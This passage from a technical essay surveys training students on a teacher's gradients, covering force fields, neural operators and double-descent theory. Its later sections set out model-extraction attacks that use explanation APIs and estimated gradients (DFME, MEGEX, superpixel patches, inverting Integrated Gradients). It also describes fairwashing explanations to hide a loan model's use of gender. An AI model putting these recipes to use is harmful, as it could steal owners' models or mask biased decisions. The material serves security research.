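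### Molecules

In the sciences, derivatives are often part of the data. For example, Christensen and von Lilienfeld used forces that come from the same quantum-chemical calculations as the energies. More recent work on molecules also uses the derivatives of the forces.

In *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025) distilled large force fields into small ones. A force field is a model that uses the positions of a group of atoms to predict their energy and the force on each one. The teachers covered a wide range of chemistry, and each student specialised in one part of it. The students trained on energies and forces from quantum-chemical calculations and on the teacher's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The Hessian is the negative of the Jacobian of the forces, so training on it is Jacobian matching with forces as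 the outputs.

The table gives the average force error of one student design, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström:

| Specialism | Training structures | Without Hessians | With Hessians | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids in water | 805 | 22.4 | 11.6 | 19.4 |
| Molecules with iodine | 11,171 | 23.4 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Single small molecules | 14,331 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Materials with yttrium | 30,436 | 32.5 | 21.3 | 45.2 |
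| Materials with a band gap | 36,150 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 31.4 |

Matching Hessians reduced the error by almost half with 805 structures and by 29 per cent with 36,150, so the benefit held up much better as the data grew than it did on CIFAR-100. The students could outperform their teachers because they also learned from the quantum-chemical results and had less chemistry to cover. They also ran up to 20 times faster than their teachers. Matching one random row of the Hessian per structure at each training step was enough, and made each step require 1.6 to 2 times as much computation.

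A few students got worse when trained with Hessians. On one large molecule, the force error of a student of a different design rose from 8.4 to 9.9. Some others predicted energies less accurately, probably because the Hessian term outweighed the energy term in the loss.

Training on the teacher's forces instead of its Hessians worked much less well. The students already had forces from quantum chemistry, so the teacher's forces could add little. Only the teacher's Hessians directly showed how the forces change as atoms move.

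These students did not need gradient access to the teacher either. A force field for $N$ atoms has $3N$ inputs and returns $3N$ forces, so by the earlier count, $1+d/k$, a gradient query is worth about two output queries. Moving one atom slightly along one axis and recomputing the forces estimates one column of the Hessian, which equals the corresponding row because the matrix is symmetric. Amin and colleagues confirm that Hessians estimated by finite differences also work.

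### Simulations

The largest measured savings come from neural operators, networks that replace numerical solvers for differential equations. The input might be the permeability of rock at every point underground, and the output might be the water pressure at a few wells. The simulation that produces the training data can also compute how the output responds to changes in the input.

*Derivative-Informed Neural Operator* (2022) trained several network designs on these derivatives as well as on the outputs. Training on the derivatives made the predicted outputs more accurate in all but one combination of design and loss. Matching a random part of a compressed Jacobian gave the best results, particularly when data were limited.

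*Derivative-informed neural operator acceleration of geometric MCMC for infinite-dimensional Bayesian inverse problems* (2024) compares training with and without derivatives, counting the computation needed for the Jacobians. To reach the same accuracy, training on outputs alone required at least 25 times as much computation to generate the data. In one case, training with derivatives used as much computation as solving the equation about 700 times, while training on outputs alone would have used as much as solving it about 116,000 times, an extrapolated figure.

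Derivatives take little computation here because the software calculates them only for a few combinations of inputs and outputs. In *Sequential infinite-dimensional Bayesian optimal experimental design with derivative-informed latent attention neural operator* (2024), $r_m$ numbers summarise the input and $r_F$ numbers summarise the output, so the compressed Jacobian takes $\min(r_m,r_F)$ solutions of a linearised version of the equation. With 100 input numbers and 20 output numbers, solving 20 linear problems gives all 2,000 derivatives. By comparison, solving the original nonlinear equation once usually means solving a series of linear ones.

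*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (Gong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to design problems, such as shaping an object to reduce drag when the incoming flow is uncertain. With the same amount of training data, operators trained with derivatives led to better designs than operators trained without them. The method also needed 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a conventional search, but that search used no neural network, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of training with derivatives.

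Sobolev training can improve a model even when the derivatives add no new data. In *Sobolev Training for Operator Learning*, Cho, Ryu and Hwang (2024) used derivatives that describe how the solution varies from place to place, not how it responds to the input, and estimated them from the solutions already in the training data. The error on one flow problem still fell from 1.09 to 0.827 per cent.

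*Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) describes a method that needs no derivative data, because it checks the student's derivatives against the linearised equation during training. This requires knowing the equation, and someone copying a closed network has no comparable equation to check against.

### Scarce data and smooth targets

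Across these experiments, gradients help most when data are scarce and the function is smooth. Scarcity matters because outputs at neighbouring inputs already determine the slope between them, so gradients add less as the data cover the input space more densely. But the smallest datasets don't always benefit most. On CIFAR-100, gradients added 1.7 points with one image per class and 6.4 with five.

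The smoother a function is, the farther its slope at a training point remains useful. Solutions to many physical equations change gradually with their inputs, but image classifiers often don't. Lee and colleagues found that the nonlinear part of a classifier's response to small input changes grew steadily during ordinary training but stayed small during adversarial training. ReLU slopes are also hard to fit. When Yuan and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, matching slopes as well improved the results by 1.0 decibel with smooth sine units but only 0.3 with ReLU.

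The output of a physical problem also tends to respond strongly to only a few combinations of its inputs, perhaps a few dozen when there are thousands of input values. *Dimension reduction for derivative-informed operator learning* (2025) describes training that matches derivatives only within small subspaces of the inputs and outputs, so the student does not have to fit slopes in directions that have little effect. Photographs have no obvious small set of such directions, and a student that matches an image classifier's gradient has to fit the slope for every pixel.

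Finally, a simulation's derivatives are those of the function the student is supposed to learn, up to numerical error, whereas an image classifier's gradients also reflect its mistakes. The CIFAR-100 teacher was wrong on 35 per cent of test images, so matching its gradients more closely need not make a student more accurate. This matters less to someone who wants a faithful copy of the teacher, because the teacher's gradients are then the right target. Gradient matching improved fidelity in every game in the Atari experiments, but Srinivas and Fleuret measured only accuracy, so their table does not show whether it also made the students less faithful on the full training set.

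The newer work strengthens the case for gradient matching mainly in science. *Operator Surrogates* (2026), for example, also concludes that derivatives can greatly improve accuracy for smooth operators. The best savings there are 25-fold or more, compared with about twofold on small photographs.

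## When does matching gradients fail to help?

Students can perform worse when they train on a teacher's exact gradients. In the experiments above, this happened on CIFAR-100 with the full training set and on Ackley's function with few points. Fisher and colleagues remark that negative results are hard to find in the published literature, so they used theory to look for them.

### Students with more parameters than data

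Their student is a random-feature model,

$$S(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{p}w_l\,\sigma(\langle\theta_l,x\rangle),$$

whose hidden vectors $\theta_l$ are random and never change. Training sets only the $p$ output weights. The teacher is $\phi(\langle\theta_0,x\rangle)$, a function of a single weighted sum of the $d$ inputs. The student sees $n$ random inputs with the teacher's outputs and its slopes along $k$ fixed random directions. The loss adds the squared errors in outputs and slopes, plus a penalty on large weights. The analysis lets $p$, $d$ and $n$ grow to infinity in fixed proportions while $k$ stays the same.

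Without slopes, the student's error on new inputs peaks at $p=n$, where it has just enough weights to fit every output exactly. Beyond that point many exact fits exist, training finds one with small weights, and the error falls again, a pattern known as double descent. With $k$ slopes per input, each input supplies $k+1$ numbers and the peak moves to $p=(k+1)n$, as if the slopes were additional independent outputs. For 1,000 inputs with one slope each, the peak moves from 1,000 weights to 2,000, so slopes help near 1,000 weights and hurt near 2,000.

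In the main example, with ReLU units, no noise and 2.345 inputs per dimension, training on slopes helped mainly students with fewer weights than inputs. When students had four times as many weights as inputs, training on slopes made them slightly better at predicting slopes but worse at predicting the function itself. When the teacher was $\phi=\arctan$ and inputs were plentiful, heavily overparameterised students predicted even the slopes better if they were trained without them. A stronger penalty on large weights flattens the peak. With the best penalty for each method, the lowest achievable error in the function was about the same with and without slopes.

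In this limit, the student can learn only the linear parts of the teacher's function and its slope. The slope of $\arctan u$ is $1/(1+u^2)$, which is the same at $u$ and $-u$ and so has no linear part. All the variation in this slope is therefore effectively noise for the student.

These comparisons add slopes without reducing the number of inputs. Fisher and colleagues also test the case where each slope counts as one output, as it would with finite differences. A total of 8.5 measurements per input dimension then allows 8.5 outputs without slopes, 4.25 inputs with one slope each, or 2.125 with three. Since $(k+1)n$ is now fixed, the peak is at the same model size for every $k$, and slopes no longer help by moving it. Students given more slopes per input predicted the function worse. One slope per input improved slope prediction in small models, but additional slopes began to hurt it in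 slightly larger ones. Counting each slope as an output is too strict for a network teacher, because one backward pass computes the slopes in all $d$ directions with about as much compute as another output.

The analysis also uses only the slopes along $k$ random directions, which leaves out most of the gradient. The full gradient of this teacher is always a multiple of $\theta_0$, so a single nonzero gradient would reveal which combination of inputs matters. The $k$ slopes reveal only $k$ of the $d$ components of $\theta_0$, a share that approaches zero as $d$ grows. Real students can use this information because they can learn their hidden features, but the student in the analysis has frozen features. The calculation relies on the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, although simulations with up to 2,000 input dimensions agree closely with its results.

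On CIFAR-100, matching gradients helped most when images were scarce. This seems to be the opposite of what the theory predicts, since a student has the most parameters relative to its data when images are scarce. But the results fit another explanation. Fisher and colleagues suggest that gradients succeed in many applications partly because there are far fewer training inputs than input dimensions. Gradients helped most with five images per class, or 0.16 images per input dimension, and hurt with the full set, which has 16 images per dimension.

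### Shifts that the softmax removes

Part of a classifier's gradient may have no effect on its predictions. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit:

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{e^{z_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}&=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\\ \nabla(z_i+g)&=\nabla z_i+\nabla g.\end{aligned}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient. In the toy network, adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes their gradients at $(2,1)$ from $(3,1)$ and $(0,2)$ to $(3,11)$ and $(0,12)$, while the probability of "cat" remains 0.993. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logit gradients may contain little information about how a network distinguishes classes.

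*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The altered network computes a term from the inner units that respond to the top left corner of the image and adds it to every logit. Heatmaps based on the logits then highlight that corner whatever the picture shows, but those based on the probabilities do not change.

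The part shared by all the logits in an ordinary classifier may measure how typical the image is, which is irrelevant to choosing between classes. This follows from Srinivas and Fleuret's interpretation of each logit as the logarithm, up to a constant, of how likely the image and the class are to occur together.

A copier can remove the shared part by differentiating log-probabilities:

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla z_i-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla z_j .$$

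Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient leaves the gradients of the log-probabilities unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy network, the log-probability of "dog" has gradient $(-2.98,\,0.99)$ before and after the change. This gradient is much larger than that of the probability itself.

Czarnecki and colleagues used this remedy in their Atari experiments. They compared it with ordinary distillation rather than with matching logit gradients, so the experiments do not show how much the remedy itself contributed.

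### Slopes that lead away from the data

Log-probability gradients can also contain parts that are irrelevant to real inputs. Photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network's outputs on photographs determine its slopes along this surface but not in directions that leave it.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank that scores loan applicants. The score gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds tax paid as a third input, which is 40 per cent of income for every applicant. Since $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}$ is always zero, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any applicant's result. But doing so changes the gradient from $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ to $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$, which makes gender look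 unimportant. A student that matched this gradient would learn how the score responds to combinations of income and tax that never occur.

They also prove the general case. For any smooth function on a smooth surface of data, and any smoothly varying choice of slopes perpendicular to the surface, some function on the whole space matches the original on the surface and has the chosen slopes there. The function's values on the surface determine only its slopes along the surface.

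They then showed that trained networks have this freedom in practice. They retrained image classifiers with a loss of the same form as the Sobolev loss, but used an invented pattern in the shape of the number 42 as the target gradient. The structural similarity between the retrained classifiers' gradient maps and this pattern was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared difference between the classifiers' original and new probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

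This freedom may partly explain why gradients saved so little data on CIFAR-100. By the earlier formula, $1+d/k$, one gradient query is worth about 32 output queries. If only 100 of the 3,072 input directions mattered for real photographs, it would be worth about 2, which is close to the measured saving. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and rough slopes or a difficult optimisation could also make the saving this small.

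Gradient components that point away from the data are more useful to an attacker looking for adversarial examples, because small changes to pixels often move an image in those directions. Such a component can be irrelevant to accuracy on real photographs but still matter for how faithfully a student reproduces the teacher's mistakes under attack.

One remedy is to project both gradients onto the data surface before comparing them. Anders and colleagues estimated the surface around an image from its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 has too few images for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and used its Jacobian to find the directions along the surface. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Projection removed most of the difference between the original and manipulated gradient maps, and the projected maps were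 also harder to manipulate.

These experiments concern explanations, so they don't show that projection produces better students. Projection may also make training harder. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models whose input gradients point in different directions, and reports that a strict restriction to the data surface failed in early tests because the objective became too hard to optimise. The closest evidence for distillation comes from neural operators, which learned well from derivatives in a few chosen directions. These were usually the directions that affected the output most, not necessarily those in which the data vary.

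A different teacher could also help. According to *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), a network's gradients align with the data surface early in training, then become less aligned as the network fits its labels more closely. Adversarial training improved the alignment on every task tested. The gradients of a teacher trained this way may therefore be more useful for copying, but a thief can't choose how the teacher is trained.

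### Small students and rough teachers

Matching slopes also takes more capacity. The CIFAR-100 training set has 50,000 images and 100 classes, so a student has to fit 5 million scores. Matching one gradient per image adds about 154 million slopes. Many of these numbers are redundant, but a student with a few million weights probably can't match them all exactly, and has to trade errors in the scores against errors in the slopes.

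Small students can still benefit from matching slopes. In the random-feature analysis, it mainly helped students with too few weights to fit everything, and the Atari students improved despite being smaller than their teachers. Matching slopes becomes harmful when they reflect details the student cannot represent.

For example, take a straight-line student and the teacher

$$F(x)=x+0.1\sin(20\pi x)$$

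on the interval from 0 to 1. The ripples change the teacher's values by at most 0.1, but its slope swings between −5.3 and 7.3. The best straight line has a slope of about 1. If the student fits ten random values, the error in its slope is typically about 0.09. If it averages the slopes at the same ten points, the error is typically about 1.4. Giving the two losses equal weight hardly helps, because the slopes dominate and the error is still about 1.3.

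Giving the gradient term less weight can prevent the harm. In this example, the best weight is about 1/4,000, which leaves the slopes with almost no influence. A weight of zero is ordinary distillation, so a copier with enough held-out data to tune the weight need not do much worse than that. Fisher and colleagues compared only weights of 0 and 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret's distillation experiments on CIFAR-100 gave outputs and gradients equal weight. Neither result rules out a gain from a smaller weight. However, tuning did not fix direct gradient matching in Lee and colleagues' experiments with robust teachers.

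Smoothing the target keeps more of the information. In the example, the slope between $x-h$ and $x+h$ differs from 1 by at most $0.1/h$, so with a step of half a unit the error is at most 0.2. The step has to be long compared with the ripples but short compared with the features worth copying. The copier can compute this slope from two outputs, without gradient access.

The best evidence that smoothing helps in distillation is Lee and colleagues' result that matching output differences over a short step improved robustness far more than matching gradients. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* reports a similar benefit in a search for an input that makes a generative model produce a desired distribution of outputs. In one synthetic test, the error was 0.49 out of a maximum of 1 with gradients from backpropagation, and 0.07 with finite differences. The finite-difference version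 also used three times as many starting points and a larger network, so smoothing may not explain all of the improvement. Running the original method from ten times as many starting points reduced its error to 0.15.

Neither remedy addresses the problem with the deep students described earlier, where the optimiser could not reduce the gradient loss at all. Srinivas and Fleuret had more success matching gradients at early layers, but accuracy improved only slightly, and the method requires access to the teacher's inner layers, which a thief would not normally have.

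### Do students acquire the gradients anyway?

If a student already learned the teacher's slopes from its outputs, there would be little point in matching them separately. Close outputs alone do not guarantee this. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* gives the example of a teacher $F(x)=x$ and a student

$$S(x)=x+\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the slopes differ by as much as 100.

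The student in this example has extremely rapid ripples. For smoother functions, a classical inequality says that if the gap between two functions of one variable never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the gap's second derivative never exceeds $L$, then their slopes differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon L}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$, that is 0.14. But the inequality requires close outputs along the whole line, and training only on real images doesn't force the student to match the teacher in directions that leave the data.

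The comparison of SDXL-Base with SDXL-Lightning, introduced earlier, comes from the same paper. SDXL-Base, the teacher, generates an image in 20 steps, and SDXL-Lightning does so in four. Both received the same random noise, and the 100 prompts covered four styles, with 25 in each. The Jacobian here describes how the generated image, in the models' compressed format, responds to small changes in the numerical encoding of the prompt. Both errors in this table are relative to the typical size of the student's own outputs or Jacobians:

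| Style | Output error | Jacobian error | Jacobian error without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.66 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Cinematic | 0.70 | 31.34 | 2.45 |
| Dark fantasy | 0.61 | 6.42 | 1.81 |
| Cartoon | 0.91 | 28.35 | 3.75 |
| All | 0.75 | 25.09 | 3.27 |

Sixteen prompts account for most of the Jacobian error. Removing them reduced the average Jacobian error from 25.09 to 3.27 but left the output error at 0.75, so output error alone did not predict where the Jacobians would disagree. A photo of a boy on a beach had an output error of 0.67 and a Jacobian error of 1.03, while a cartoon of a child flying a kite had an output error of 0.92 and a Jacobian error of 182.5. The overall average Jacobian error is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 43.4.

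This is limited evidence that students can match outputs but miss gradients, because the outputs did not match closely either. An output error of 0.75 is large, and SDXL-Lightning's training included an adversarial objective that does not directly minimise the difference from the teacher's image. A student that matched the outputs more closely might also have had a more accurate Jacobian.

Evidence about the inside of smaller networks is only indirect. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared students with teachers of the same design and found that distillation does not necessarily give them similar features (the values of their inner units). The similarity was low even when both networks started from the same weights. But networks with different features can still compute the same function, in which case their input gradients are also the same. Nam and colleagues' experiments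 provide more direct evidence. Their perturbations brought students' Jacobians closer to the teacher's, so ordinary distillation had left some of the difference uncorrected.

The largest errors in the SDXL measurement also raise doubts about whether a student should match the teacher's slopes at those prompts. An error 182.5 times the student's typical Jacobian is possible only if the teacher's Jacobian for that prompt is more than a hundred times as large as the student's usually is. The paper suggests that the two models may have been generating visually different images for such prompts. A slope that steep can hold only over a tiny change in the prompt, as with the ripples above. Sobolev training would penalise the student for its much gentler slope there, but the paper did not test whether matching the teacher's slope would improve the images.

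## How many queries do gradients save an attacker who trains a copy?

Nobody has recovered a full-size image classifier exactly, so an attacker trains a copy on whatever the owner's service returns. The most likely source of gradients is an explanation API.

### Why explanations leak gradients

Companies add explanations to their services because people affected by an automated medical, hiring or court decision want to know the reasons for it. For an image classifier, the simplest explanation is the input gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. A map of these slopes, called a saliency map, highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. In the toy network, the explanation of the cat score at $(2,1)$ would be $(3,1)$, meaning that a small change to the first input affects the score three times as much as the same change to the second.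 A service that returns this map answers a gradient query.

Other explanations process the gradient first. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients, which Google Cloud has offered to its customers, averages them along a straight line from a blank image to the input, then multiplies the result by the input. LIME and SHAP can score features from outputs alone.

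### Small image classifiers

Milli and colleagues tested how much raw gradients help on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They trained each teacher on 40,000 or 50,000 images and set aside 10,000 others, without labels, for the attacker. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and trained on a random sample of the attacker's images. Some students matched only the teacher's outputs, while others used Sobolev training.

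A small convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy on MNIST after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10 the same design took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. The savings for all the teachers were:

| Teacher | Images | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1,000-fold |
| Two layers | MNIST | 100-fold |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 100-fold |
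| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | at least 100-fold |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold |

VGG11 and ResNet-18 are standard image classifiers with 11 and 18 layers. The tenfold saving with these networks was in reaching 75 per cent accuracy, well below what they can achieve on CIFAR-10, and the experiment does not show whether it would hold for a closer copy. Milli and colleagues also measured only accuracy, not fidelity.

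These savings depend on how many gradients came with each query, which Milli and colleagues do not state. In their one-layer experiment, at least, each query must have returned a gradient for every class, because one query was enough to match the teacher's accuracy. The classifier computes ten logits $z_i=\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i$ and applies the softmax, so by the formula in the previous section, the gradient of $\log p_i$ is $w_i-\sum_j p_j w_j$. The subtracted average is the same for every class and doesn't affect the predictions, so ten such gradients, together with the probabilities, determine the whole classifier. A single gradient is one vector of 784 numbers, which can't determine the weights for ten classes. Milli and colleagues explain the result with a formula for a model with a single output, which has only one gradient per query.

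An MNIST query would then have returned 7,850 numbers (10 probabilities and 7,840 slopes) and required ten backward passes. An explanation API might return only the gradient for the predicted class. If an attacker had to send each image ten times to collect all the gradients, a 100-fold saving would shrink to tenfold, and the tenfold saving on VGG11 and ResNet-18 would disappear. The saving might shrink less in practice, because one gradient from each of ten images could be more useful than ten gradients from one image.

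The number of gradients may also explain why Srinivas and Fleuret found a saving of only about twofold on CIFAR-100. Their students matched only one of the Jacobian's 100 rows and had a different design from the teacher.

### An attacker who knows less

A real attacker may not know the teacher's architecture, so Milli and colleagues tested several pairs in which the student's architecture differed from the teacher's. On MNIST, gradients still reduced the number of queries 100-fold when a two-layer network copied a one-layer one. When a one-layer network copied a two-layer one, the saving was tenfold at first, but a one-layer student can't represent a two-layer teacher. On CIFAR-10, gradients gave a tenfold saving when VGG11 copied ResNet-18, but very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11. Milli and colleagues suggest that gradients help more when the student is more complex than the teacher,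 though they say they don't know how to rank VGG11 and ResNet-18 by complexity.

An attacker who lacks suitable images can send random Gaussian noise as queries instead. Gradients had a larger advantage over outputs with these queries. The small convolutional network reached 84 per cent on MNIST after 10 gradient queries, but only 71 per cent after 10,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 per cent, it reached 50 per cent after 10 gradient queries and 11 per cent after 10,000 output queries. This is probably because a classifier gives similar probabilities to most noise images, so its outputs reveal little, while its gradients still depend on the weights throughout the network. All of these students, including those trained with gradients, were worse than those trained on real images.

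### Letting a generator invent the queries

Noise is a crude substitute for data, so data-free extraction trains a second network, the generator, to make better queries. The generator turns random numbers into an image, which the attacker sends to the teacher. The student learns to reduce the gap between its outputs and the teacher's, while the generator learns to produce images that widen it. The images don't have to be recognizable, as long as the two networks give different outputs for them. Jafari and colleagues' method, described earlier, also adjusts inputs to widen the gap, but without a generator.

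To train the generator, the attacker has to know how the gap $\ell$ changes with the image:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(F(x),S(x)\big)=J_F^\top\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial F}+J_S^\top\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S}.$$

The attacker can compute everything here except $J_F$. Suppose a student of the toy network returns $2(x_1+x_2)$ for "cat" and $x_1+x_2$ for "dog". At $(2,1)$ the teacher's outputs are 7 and 2 and the student's are 6 and 3, so the sum of the absolute differences is 2. The teacher's part of the gradient is the first row of $J_F$ minus the second, $(3,-1)$. The student's part is $-(2,2)+(1,1)=(-1,-1)$. The total is $(2,-2)$, so the generator should increase $x_1$ and decrease $x_2$. Moving the image to $(2.1,\,0.9)$ raises the sum to 2.4.

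WPI's *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, introduced an attack known as DFME, which estimates this gradient from outputs. It sends a second query a short step $\varepsilon$ away in a random direction $u$ of length 1, and uses

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\approx\frac{d\,\big(\ell(x+\varepsilon u)-\ell(x)\big)}{\varepsilon}\,u .$$

For small steps, the estimate is right on average, but a single estimate is very noisy. With 3,072 inputs, it is typically about 55 times as long as the true gradient and nearly perpendicular to it, so the generator has to learn from the average over many estimates.

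*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) replaces the estimated gradients with gradients from an explanation API. It assumes that the service returns the gradient of every class's probability, so the attacker can compute the generator's training signal exactly. The method needs only a single vector–Jacobian product from the teacher, rather than the full Jacobian. To return that product, however, a service would have to accept the attacker's weights for the outputs, which explanation APIs generally don't allow.

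The saving in queries per round is small. Both attacks train the generator on one batch of images and the student on five, and DFME needs one extra batch for its estimate. MEGEX therefore uses six batches where DFME uses seven. Any larger saving has to come from a better-trained generator. The teacher in the main experiment was a 34-layer network with 95.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the student had 18 layers:

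| Queries | DFME | MEGEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

These are averages over five runs. Miura and colleagues restarted any run that was still below 40 per cent after 10 million queries, so the counts leave out the queries from failed attempts.

A 2024 version of MEGEX compares the two attacks at equal accuracy. According to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 attacks that use explanations, it found that DFME needed 20 million queries to reach 81.13 per cent and MEGEX needed 2.5 million, an eightfold saving. But DFME had originally reached 88.1 per cent with 20 million queries. Interpolating between the published results for MEGEX, it would need roughly 7 million to match that, which reduces the saving to about threefold.

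Gradients made no difference on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where both attacks reached 92.5 per cent with 2 million queries. A follow-up paper, also titled *MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022), suggests that training the generator better could hardly help on SVHN, because students learned about as well with an untrained generator.

The choice of loss mattered as much as the gradients did. The results above use a loss that first converts probabilities back into logits by taking their logarithms and subtracting the mean. With an ordinary divergence between the probabilities, MEGEX and DFME both stopped at 72.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. Miura and colleagues attribute this to gradients that are too small to train the generator, a problem that knowing the gradients exactly does not solve.

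MEGEX uses gradients to train only the generator. The student learns from outputs alone, so this is not Sobolev training, and for five of every six batches the attack makes no use of the gradients the service could return. An attack that also trained the student on gradients might need fewer queries.

Even the smaller figure of 2.5 million queries is far more than the 10,000 images available to the attacker in Milli and colleagues' experiments. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, notes that saving queries matters most where the owner charges for each one. Relevant data can also reduce the number of queries needed, as the next experiments show.

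### Estimating gradients over patches

Larger images give attackers more reason to estimate gradients with fewer queries. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so estimating a gradient one input value at a time takes 150,529 queries. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, CVPR 2024) describes a method that needs on the order of a hundred.

Their method divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The attacker shifts one colour channel of a whole patch by the same small amount and queries the teacher with the shifted photograph. The change in output, divided by the shift, is the sum of the slopes across the patch. A typical patch has 900 or more pixels, so a photograph has about 56 patches, and querying each patch once per colour channel takes roughly 170 queries. The attacker discards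 the weaker slopes, rescales the rest, and trains the student so that its own pixel gradients, averaged over the same patches, form a similar pattern. The student also learns the teacher's outputs on the shifted photographs.

Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 real photographs to copy a 34-layer network that classified 200 bird species with 77.1 per cent accuracy. Their copy, trained with patch gradients, reached 61.21 per cent accuracy and agreed with the original on 67.48 per cent of test images. The next best method reached 56.39 per cent accuracy and 58.44 per cent agreement. It needed at least 20,000 photographs to match the accuracy that patch gradients gave with 10,000.

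These comparisons hold the number of photographs fixed but not the number of queries. At 170 queries each, 20,000 photographs take about 3.4 million queries. The method suits an attacker who has few relevant images and can make many queries. With an explanation API, one request per photograph could supply a full gradient, though Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

They also tested DFME on the bird classifier. It needed 4.1 million queries to reach 48.82 per cent, and training collapsed in two of ten runs. With 10,000 relevant photographs to guide the generator, it reached 52.31 per cent after 1.5 million queries. The photographs cut the number of queries by a factor of nearly three. Gradients gave MEGEX a similar reduction against the stronger DFME baseline, though on a different task.

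The patch method also depends on precise inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues shift the pixels by 0.00001, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per channel, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A service that accepts only such files would round the shift away. The attacker would then need larger steps, which increase the error from curvature.

### Does processing the gradient protect the model?

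If a service has to offer explanations, the owner might hope that processed gradients reveal less than raw ones. SmoothGrad is a weak defence in theory, because averaging and differentiation can change places. For noise $\xi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\xi)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\xi)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed version of the function, so a student that matches SmoothGrad learns the slopes of a slightly smoothed teacher. Smoothing doesn't change the slopes of a linear model. For a single ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, it replaces the slope's jump from 0 to 1 at zero with a gradual rise, from 0.16 one standard deviation below zero to 0.84 one standard deviation above. A gradual slope may be easier for a student to fit, for the reasons given in the previous section.

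Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between raw and SmoothGrad gradients, even though they averaged only ten noisy gradients per query. The noise had the same standard deviation as the images on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it was 1,000 times as large, because that setting gave the clearest maps. The MNIST result is hard to interpret, since noise of that size would hide any digit.

In the 2022 follow-up, Miura and colleagues trained the generator with SmoothGrad instead of the raw gradient, and this hindered data-free extraction on CIFAR-10. The student's final accuracy was about 40 per cent when the service averaged one or ten noisy gradients, and about 60 per cent when it averaged 25. With raw gradients, the student reached high accuracy early. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler task with a smaller teacher, SmoothGrad made little difference.

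The two attacks use the gradients differently, which may explain the disagreement. Milli and colleagues' student only needs gradients that help it learn, and those of a blurred teacher may work well. The generator in MEGEX uses the gradient to change a particular image so that the student's and teacher's outputs differ more, and a gradient from a nearby noisy image can point in the wrong direction. Averaging more gradients made the explanations cleaner for users, but it also improved the attacker's student.

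Accuracy of 40 to 60 per cent is also below what DFME achieved on CIFAR-10 without explanations. An attacker who finds that the processed gradients mislead the generator can ignore them and estimate the gradient from outputs, so SmoothGrad can remove the advantage of explanations in this attack but leaves the attacker no worse off than without them.

The follow-up also tested Integrated Gradients. With a blank image as the starting point, the explanation is

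$$IG(x)=x\odot\int_0^1\nabla f(tx)\,dt,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Miura and colleagues tried to undo the averaging by querying the image and a slightly brighter copy, $(1+\alpha)x$. If the gradient is constant between the two,

$$\frac{IG((1+\alpha)x)-IG(x)}{\alpha}=x\odot\nabla f(x).$$

For the toy network's cat score, the explanation is $(6,1)$ at $(2,1)$ and $(6.6,\,1.1)$ at $(2.2,\,1.1)$. Their difference divided by 0.1 is $(6,1)$, and dividing each entry by the matching entry of the input $(2,1)$ gives the gradient, $(3,1)$.

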